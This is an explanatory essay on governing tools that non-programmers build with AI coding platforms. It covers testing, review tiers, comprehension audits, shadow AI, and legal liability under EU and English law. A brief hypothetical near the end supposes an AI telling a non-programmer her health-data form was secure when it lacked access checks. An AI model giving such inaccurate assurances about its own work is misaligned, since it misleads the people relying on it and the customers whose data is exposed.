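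Logs record who used a tool and what the tool did. They help establish how much harm a fault caused, as they did in Indiana after the Power Apps exposure, but they don't prevent the fault. Before anything goes wrong, an owner should find out where the logs are, who can read them and how long they last. She should also know how to return to the previous version of the tool, because doing so limits the harm from a bad repair.

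The organization should also keep a tool's acceptance tests with the tool, along with the reason for each expected answer. If the HR officer adds a test for an employee who worked overtime and notes that the firm excludes overtime from holiday pay, her successor will notice if a new version of the tool includes it.

Engineer review can find faults that an author doesn't know how to look for, such as a missing access check. Organizations have to limit it to tools above some threshold of risk because engineers have little time. If a firm has two engineers who can each review three tools a month thoroughly, and its staff make ten tools a month, at least four must go without a thorough review. The engineers would also have no time to review later changes to the other six. A firm that sends every tool to its engineers will probably get a lot of approvals without comments.

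An organization can give a tool an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. Before that date, the owner confirms that people still need the tool, runs the tests, and checks that the stated purpose and list of users are up to date. Tools that nobody needs are then retired instead of being left online with old data. However, an automatic shutdown could cause a serious failure if, for example, it stopped the holiday-pay calculator on the morning of a pay run. For tools like that, a missed date should trigger an alert to a manager instead of a shutdown.

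The last duty is a handover when the owner leaves. Her successor should run the tests, find the pay file and make one small change while she is still there to answer questions. A document alone isn't enough, because she may not realize what she has left out. If nobody is willing to take over the tool, the organization should plan to retire it.

### Comprehension gates

None of these duties ensures that anyone understands the tool, and the experiment by Balepur and colleagues suggests that a working tool is poor evidence that its author understands it. An organization can test understanding directly with a comprehension gate, which holds back a new tool or a change until someone has explained it to another person.

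Suppose the HR officer's firm decides to include overtime in holiday pay after all, and she has the AI change the calculator. Before releasing the new version, she explains to the payroll manager whose pay will change, which test shows the change and how to restore the old version. The payroll manager might ask what happens to someone who worked overtime in only one of the 12 weeks. If she can answer only by reading out the AI's summary, she delays the release. If the tool is important enough that someone must explain its code, an engineer can do that, because requiring it of the HR officer would effectively ban her from making tools.

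This kind of gate might not reveal many mistakes. Restating the AI's method didn't make Virk and Liu's participants reliable at finding its flaws, and people can explain a method clearly without noticing that it is wrong. The gate's main benefit is probably that at least two people know what the tool is supposed to do after the change, so its author isn't the only one who can answer for it.

### Comprehension audits

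Checking every change takes time, so an organization could check a sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it.

The auditors choose which work to review and study its code, design and history without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. It resembles an oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions. No one has to know everything, but at least one person present must be able to explain each important aspect. The team must have an in-depth understanding of the design, the code's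 behavior and the process behind it, but it doesn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals don't face discipline for a failure, which should give them less reason to bluff. If an expert has left, the people who keep extending that person's work get a limited time to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

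A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. The formula for the chance of at least one error in a spreadsheet also gives the chance that random audits will find at least one piece of work that nobody properly understands, if the auditors recognize every case and the cases are independent. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this takes:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
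|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Sampling is less useful when a single tool could do great harm. A firm with one payroll calculator should examine it whether or not the sample includes it.

Bodkin and colleagues analyzed public AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub to show that human attention is falling. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. In the later period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and at least 17% of accepted pull requests showed traces of AI. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for the others.

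However, the share of pull requests that got any human review held steady at about 80% for those with no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. The big drop was among 42 accounts that submit huge numbers of pull requests, mostly through automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% at the later low point. In projects that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%.

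Reviewers may be making as much effort as before, even though comments per line have fallen. If the typical contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, each contributor gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total (2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of pull requests, but it fits He and colleagues' finding that reviewers at one company had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback. Comments per line might also have fallen because AI-written code is wordier, or because AI reviewers now catch small problems that people used to comment on. Comments measure attention at best, so these figures don't show how much anyone understood the code.

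Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature, and they propose a pilot of at least 22 audits in which they would want two auditors to agree at least 90% of the time. Even a pilot with no failures would be hard to interpret, because the staff might all understand their work or the audits might miss those who don't. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also be reluctant to fail it.

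The full procedure takes too long for most small tools. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. The HR officer would also fail because she can't explain how the code works, though she might pass together with an engineer who had read it. For ordinary organizations, a half-hour version makes more sense. Once a quarter, someone from another department could pick a few tools from the inventory and ask their owners what each one does, what data it reads, and what they would do if it stopped working.

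### Three tools and who approves them

To scale these duties to risk, an organization needs to sort its tools into tiers. It can ask who relies on a tool, what data it holds, what it can change, and how easily someone could notice and undo a mistake. The worst answer should decide the tier, because a tool with only five users can still leak medical records. The Federal Reserve similarly uses a model's purpose and its effect on the business to decide how closely a bank should examine it. The scheme below is one possible version.

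| Tool | Who approves it | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Personal file-renamer | The author | A trial on copies of the files |
| Team dashboard on internal data | The team's manager, after the data owner agrees to the access | Acceptance tests, a comparison with the source data, and a platform that enforces login and read-only access |
| Customer form that stores health details | A senior manager, after an engineer and the data owner both agree | A code review, attempts to reach other customers' records, and a plan for maintenance and leaks |

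The file-renamer names an employee's photos by date. Its worst likely fault is giving two photos from the same day the same name, so that one overwrites the other. The author can check for this by copying a folder, running the tool on the copy and counting the files before and after. She should also keep a backup when she runs it on the real folder. A form or a second signature would take more time than it is worth. But if she wants to run the tool on a shared drive, other people's files are at risk, and the tool should move up a tier.

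The dashboard is harder to judge. The Canadian guidance includes a sample prompt for one that shows a team's completed and upcoming tasks, with a weekly timeline and filters for each team member. A task name such as "prepare redundancy letters" could reveal confidential plans, and the filters would let a manager compare how much each person gets done. The data owner therefore has to decide which tasks the dashboard may show and to whom. The author can then check that it shows the same number of tasks as the original system, including tasks with no due date or two people assigned.

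The manager can approve the dashboard without an engineer reading all the code if the dashboard runs on an approved platform that requires a company login and gives it read-only access to the data. An engineer may still need to set up the connection. The dashboard should have an inventory entry, an owner and an expiry date. It needs a new approval if someone lets it change tasks, adds salaries or shares it with clients. One prompt could make any of these changes, so the platform should block them until someone approves.

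The third tool is a form on a gym's website where new customers report injuries and heart conditions. A mistake in the dashboard can usually be fixed later, but nobody can take back health details once strangers have copied them. An engineer who didn't build the form should read the code that stores and retrieves the answers, then log in as one test customer and try to fetch another's record. The data owner decides which questions are necessary, which staff may see the answers, and when to delete them. The author tests the form with invented customers until these checks and decisions are finished.

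The gym's director can then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, but her signature shouldn't replace the engineer's. If the gym has no engineer, it can pay an outside one or use an established form service, though someone still has to check that service's settings. It could also ask customers only whether they would like to discuss their health with a trainer before they start, which would leave far less data to steal and cost less than a security review.

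In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it, provided that people know the model's limitations and suitable controls are in place. A similar exception would be reasonable for the dashboard, perhaps with a two-week limit and a notice that the figures are provisional. It would be a bad idea for the health form, because a notice doesn't protect anyone whose details leak.

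### Whether strict rules drive tools out of sight

People may avoid all these duties by keeping their tools secret. The NCSC sees the same problem with shadow AI, which is AI services that staff use without approval. *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* (CIR Magazine) reports that, according to the NCSC, employees often turn to these services because the approved tools don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved AI tools. That figure doesn't measure how many have secretly built software, but it suggests that many would ignore a rule they found inconvenient.

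A stricter review can find fewer faults overall if it leads more people to hide their tools. Suppose a strict review finds 80% of the faults in the tools it covers, but half of all tools stay hidden. It then finds 40% of all faults, assuming hidden tools have as many faults on average as the rest. A lighter review that finds 50% of the faults in the tools it covers, but leaves only one tool in ten hidden, finds 45%. With these invented numbers, the strict review finds more only if fewer than about 44% of tools stay hidden. The calculation leaves out the risky tools that strict rules may deter people from building.

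The most extreme rule is a complete ban on AI-built tools, which is simple to explain and could make sense for a short time or in a unit where any leak would be disastrous. Elsewhere it would stop useful tools as well as dangerous ones, and people who ignored it would be afraid to ask an engineer for help. Narrow bans are more promising. Infosecurity Magazine's checklist would forbid people to build their own login systems or encryption and would provide approved versions to plug in. Authors lose very little under such a ban, because plugging in an approved login is probably less work than building one.

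Approved platforms make it easier to follow the rules than to avoid them. If a platform provides a web address, a company login, logs and backups in a few minutes, an author has a good reason to use it. The platform can also add her tool to the inventory automatically. The main danger is that people will treat approval of the platform as approval of every tool on it. People may also go back to whatever worked before if the platform lacks something they want, such as a connection to the calendar that everyone uses.

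A sandbox is a place where people can experiment without touching real data or systems. It suits beginners and prototypes, and an organization can allow almost anything inside it. But invented data is usually tidier than real data. The HR officer's calculator might work perfectly in a sandbox if the test data doesn't include an employee with unpaid weeks. Masked data, which is real data with names and other identifying details replaced, would reveal more problems, though people can sometimes still identify a colleague from an unusual salary or work pattern. The organization also needs a quick way to move a successful tool out of the sandbox, because an author who has to wait three months for approval may upload the real data instead.

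*You cannot manage what you do not know* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice on shadow AI, which is to combine realistic policies, open communication and secure alternatives, and to aim to reduce the risk without assuming that it will disappear. An organization could start by letting people register, without penalty, the tools they have already built. Some tools will stay hidden anyway, which is another reason to limit access to the data. If an employee's account can't export customers' health details, a tool she builds in secret can't easily expose them.

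## Who is answerable when the tool causes harm

Suppose the gym puts its health form online without asking an engineer to review it. A membership assistant in Dublin builds the form with Lovable, tests it with a few invented customers and shows it to the director, who approves it. The server never checks who is requesting a record. Six months later, a stranger works through the customer numbers one at a time and copies records of 2,000 people's injuries and heart conditions.

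| Party | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Author (the assistant) | The prompts, the questions on the form, the tests | That she couldn't tell whether the form was secure |
| Approver (the director) | Whether the form went online | That no engineer had examined it |
| Employer (the gym) | Rules for staff, training, money for a review | That a leak of health details would harm customers |
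| Platform (Lovable) | Default settings, hosting, security scans | That such apps often lack access checks, and perhaps that this one did |
| Model provider | How the AI tends to write code | How often its model leaves out such checks in tests |

Probably none of them knew about the missing check. Lovable may have been best placed to find out. An outside researcher scanned 1,645 apps built with it and found critical flaws in 170, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. But customers who want compensation don't usually have to prove that anybody knew, because much of the relevant law bases liability on a party's role.

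### The employer's liability

In English and Irish law, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and US law has a similar rule. Courts ask how closely the wrongful act was connected to the employee's job.

The UK Supreme Court applied this test to a data leak in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business. The gym would have a much weaker argument, because its assistant built the form to help the gym.

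Banning AI-built tools might not protect the gym either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the employer still had to pay. The driver was doing his job in a forbidden way. That also fairly describes an employee who secretly builds a form for work.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, usually carelessness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives the gym's customers a more direct claim. It places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and here the controller is the gym. Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* likewise treats the customer company as the controller and Lovable as the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

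Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the harm that a leak could do. Where appropriate, the measures include regular testing. The article does not require anyone to read the code of every tool. But a gym that stored customers' heart conditions and never tested whether one customer's account could open another's record would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

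The gym would also have the burden of proof. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove that it was adequate. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the court held that a controller can't escape liability just by blaming someone who works under its authority, so the gym couldn't defend itself just by blaming its AI assistant.

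Customers can claim compensation for any financial loss or distress they can show they suffered. The regulator can also fine the gym for breaching Article 32, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for small businesses are normally far below the maximum.

The gym must report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A proposed amendment would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report only if the risk is likely to be high (LexBlog, 2025). The gym would probably still have to report, because leaked heart conditions are likely to count as a high risk. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

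Customers could also try to sue the assistant for negligence, although the gym is more likely to have money or insurance. English law lets an employer recover its losses from a careless employee, though employers rarely try. German labor courts protect employees more explicitly. An employee usually pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the damage for ordinary negligence, and most or all of it for gross negligence. Under that approach, it would matter a lot whether the gym had told her to get a review and whether she had ignored the instruction.

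### What the providers' terms cover

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in August, make the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating what the AI produces. Lovable provides the output "as is" and caps its total liability at the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months. If the gym pays $25 a month, the cap is $300, or 15 cents for each customer whose record leaked. The cap doesn't apply where the law forbids it.

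The form may also have broken Lovable's terms from the start. Users must not put sensitive categories of data into the service unless their plan or a separate agreement allows it. If they do, they must cover Lovable's costs when someone makes a claim against it over that data, so the gym could end up paying for claims against Lovable as well as claims against itself.

It also matters who clicked "accept", because someone who accepts terms for a company promises that they have the authority to do so. If the assistant signed up with a personal account, Lovable could argue that its contract is with her and that she owes the indemnity. A court might disagree, but she should not have to go to court to settle the question. Lovable may treat an account with a work email address as managed by the employer, which would at least let the gym take control of the form if she leaves.

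Other providers use similar terms. A mid-2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made business customers solely responsible for their use of the output and for judging its accuracy. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Devin, require the customer to decide whether output suits the customer's purpose and where a person should review it.

Providers do accept some risks. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises, with exceptions, to indemnify customers who use its models through its programming interface against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. That promise would help a customer accused of copying code, but it would not help a gym whose code leaks health records.

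A provider can reasonably reply that it doesn't know what the customer will build. A missing check that is harmless in a quiz is serious in a health form. But many customers come to companies like Lovable because they can't write code, so they can't do the review that the terms require. The terms settle only which party to the contract pays.

The contracts also don't bind the gym's customers, who never agreed to them. A model provider can pass responsibility to the platform, and the platform can pass it to the gym, but the gym can't use either contract as a defence against its customers' claims. Customers can also claim against Lovable under the GDPR if it breached its own duties as a processor, such as by leaving its servers insecure. It is less clear whether a missing check in the AI's code would count as such a breach.

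### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, one day earlier than the original text stated, because of a correction in May 2026.

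The directive works through national laws, and many countries were late. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

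A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, and will presume a defect if the company fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions, but this will be difficult if none of its staff understand the code.

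The directive allows a defense that a defect was undiscoverable, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a company can't meet it by showing that its author couldn't read code. Any competent security engineer could have found the gym's missing check.

Even so, the directive probably wouldn't help most of the gym's customers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Copying a health record doesn't destroy or corrupt it. A customer who developed a recognized psychological condition because of the leak might have a claim, but one who was only upset or embarrassed would have to rely on the GDPR.

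Many purely internal tools fall outside the directive for the same reason. If somebody is underpaid because of the HR officer's calculator, the loss is only financial. But an internal tool can still be covered. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and coverage can start when the product is first used in a commercial activity, even if nobody ever sells it. If an employee's AI-built program controls a warehouse door and the door injures a visitor, the firm may have to pay as the manufacturer.

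In that case the platform might also be liable, if a court accepted that generating the code with AI made it the manufacturer of a defective component. The platform couldn't use its $300 cap against the visitor, because the directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's rights.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent harm, not compensate for it. It requires manufacturers to design connected products securely and to fix vulnerabilities. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027.

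Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products already on sale. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty took effect on time and still gives December 2027 as the date for the rest of the Act. The Commission has slightly narrowed the Act's scope, for instance by excluding most motorcycles, but this does not affect office software.

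Internal tools are more clearly exempt from this Act than from the directive, because the Act applies only to products made available on the market. The European Commission's non-binding *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that making a product for one's own use doesn't count. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the example of software that a company's IT team builds only for internal use. A tool made by an HR officer should be treated the same way.

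The gym's form has users outside the company, but it would probably be exempt too. Ordinary websites and standalone online services aren't covered unless they support another product, such as an app that customers install. If the gym turned the form into a phone app and offered it in an app store, the app and the server behind it would probably be covered. An author could make that change with one prompt without realizing it had legal consequences.

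### When a clinician's tool becomes a medical device

In medicine, the legal status of a home-made tool can depend on what its maker intends it to do. Under UK guidance, software is a medical device if the intended purpose is to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease or injury. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, a review by doctors who use the technique themselves, propose three tiers:

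| Tier | Kind of tool | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal, with no patient data and no bearing on clinical decisions | The author's own testing, with basic documentation |
| 2 | Administrative or workflow tool for a team | A second person reviews the logic, and a named person maintains it |
| 3 | Faces patients, holds identifiable data or can directly influence clinical decisions | Formal validation and review by the institution before use, ideally with a professional developer |

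One of the examples from Ong and colleagues is a tool that calculates the time since a patient's last eye injection. The doctor who needed it built it in under 15 minutes, and it saves about 30 seconds per patient. Ong and colleagues put it in tier 1 because only its author uses it and it does simple arithmetic. That seems slightly generous, since doctors use the interval to decide when to give the next injection. But the tool's results are easy to check against a calendar, and somebody reviewed both the code and the results.

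The other example is the Cataract Calendar, which won a hackathon at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Patients often stop using their eyedrops early or lose track of complicated schedules. The calendar uses the date of surgery, the eye operated on and whether the patient has diabetes to produce a printable month-by-month schedule of drops. Its makers built the prototype with Lovable. Ong and colleagues put it in tier 2 and expect it to reach tier 3 when patients start using it, so they plan further checks and a hospital review before the pilot.

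A calendar that only displays what a surgeon has prescribed might not be a medical device. If it began to choose the drops or doses, it would be much closer to treatment. That might take very little new code, so a reviewer who looked only at the size of the change could miss that the tool had started making treatment decisions.

Ong and colleagues don't specify who has to sign for a tier 3 tool. Medical device law is more specific. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the device meets the requirements. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body normally has to certify it too. Hospitals that make devices only for their own use are exempt, but they still have to meet safety requirements, justify why no equivalent product on the market will do, and publish a declaration. In England, clinical safety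 standards for health software also require approval by a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management.

A doctor who builds a useful calculator therefore can't make it a lawful medical device with only their own signature. Whoever takes on the manufacturer's duties, usually the hospital or a company, must sign for it. This is stricter than the gym's approval, which the director could have signed after a short demonstration.

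### Whether ignorance excuses the author

Liability determines who pays, but people also want to know whether the assistant deserves blame. Ignorance usually excuses a person from blame. Someone who gives a friend a sandwich, with no reason to suspect it contains nuts, isn't to blame for the friend's allergic reaction.

Philosophers have long recognized that ignorance does not always excuse harm. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight by giving too much oxygen. He didn't know about the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith traces the blame to his earlier failure to read it.

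This explanation doesn't fit the assistant very well. She had no duty to learn programming, so her inability to read code isn't itself a fault. A better argument is that she released the form knowing that it would store people's heart conditions, that she couldn't tell whether it was secure, and that nobody else had reviewed it. She didn't know about the missing check in the code, but she could have waited to release the form.

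W. K. Clifford made a similar argument in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it. Clifford adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived the voyage.

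How much checking she owed depends on what could go wrong. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose a security review costs €1,500 and would prevent a leak that does €200 of harm to each of 2,000 customers, or €400,000 in total. The review is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 0.375%. The assistant can't estimate that chance accurately, but she would need a good reason to think it was so low. For a form that collects lunch orders, the possible harm might be €100, and no one could blame her for skipping a €1,500 review.

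English negligence law also makes little allowance for people who lack a skill they need. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. The court was more lenient in *Wells v Cooper* (1958), where a householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand. He had to show only the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, and he won. Building a lunch-order form is like fitting a door handle, but storing 2,000 medical histories online is more like rewiring a house, which a sensible amateur would leave to an electrician.

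The assistant is hard to blame, mainly because she may not have realized any of this. We rely on things we can't inspect, such as lifts and medicines, and we are usually right to, because somebody competent has checked them. She may have assumed that Lovable had checked her form. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, and that this is much rarer than we tend to think. If she had never heard of access checks and the AI had told her the form was secure, he might well excuse her.

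Her excuse would be weaker if the platform had warned her clearly or the gym had a rule about health data. It would also do little to excuse the director, whose job was to ask who had checked the form. Even if everyone involved were excused, the gym would still owe its customers compensation.

### Moral crumple zones

The assistant is also the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organizations behind it.

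One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and lost control. Many accounts emphasized pilot error. Elish points out that pilots had little practice at flying manually because of automation, yet had to take over in an emergency.

Terms that make an author solely responsible for reviewing code she can't read could easily create a crumple zone. A gym could easily do the same by firing its assistant after the leak and changing nothing else. The next assistant would use the same platform with the same defaults and ask the same director for approval.

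But the pilots had to deal with the failure when it happened, whereas the assistant and the director could take as long as they liked before putting the form online. Although she had little control over the code, they had a lot of control over whether to use it. They can be responsible for that decision even if nobody involved could have written or corrected a line of the program.

This reply works best against someone who was free to say no. If the director had told the assistant to have the form online by Friday, or had dismissed her question about security, most of the responsibility for deploying it would be his. The reply is also a poor reason to excuse the platform. Lovable could protect thousands of authors by adding an access check or a scan once, which would probably cost far less than each author hiring an engineer. The director can be fully responsible for a reckless approval while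 the platform is responsible for an unsafe default, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

### How open-source projects assign responsibility

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. In its documentation, *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. A February 2026 version also provided an "Assisted-by" tag to disclose the use of AI.

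The Linux kernel's policy on AI code came out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, where human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to document the consensus but not to enforce it. The project can't easily tell whether contributors have read the code they submit.

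The sign-off certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's license, not that the code works. The license disclaims any warranty, so "full responsibility" mostly means that contributors have to explain and fix their code, without promising to compensate users. A business that stores customers' data can't limit its responsibility in this way.

Contributors can also have duties outside the project. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, reminds contributors to follow any restrictions on AI tools that apply to them, including their employer's policy. An employee who breaks such a policy could be disciplined at work even if the project accepts her code.

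The kernel's rule is fair because people have a real choice about whether to accept it. Nobody has to contribute, contributors are supposed to be able to read what they submit, and an experienced maintainer can still refuse it. Someone who can't review the code can't meet the conditions for submitting it. If the gym copied the rule word for word, its assistant would have to promise a review she couldn't do.
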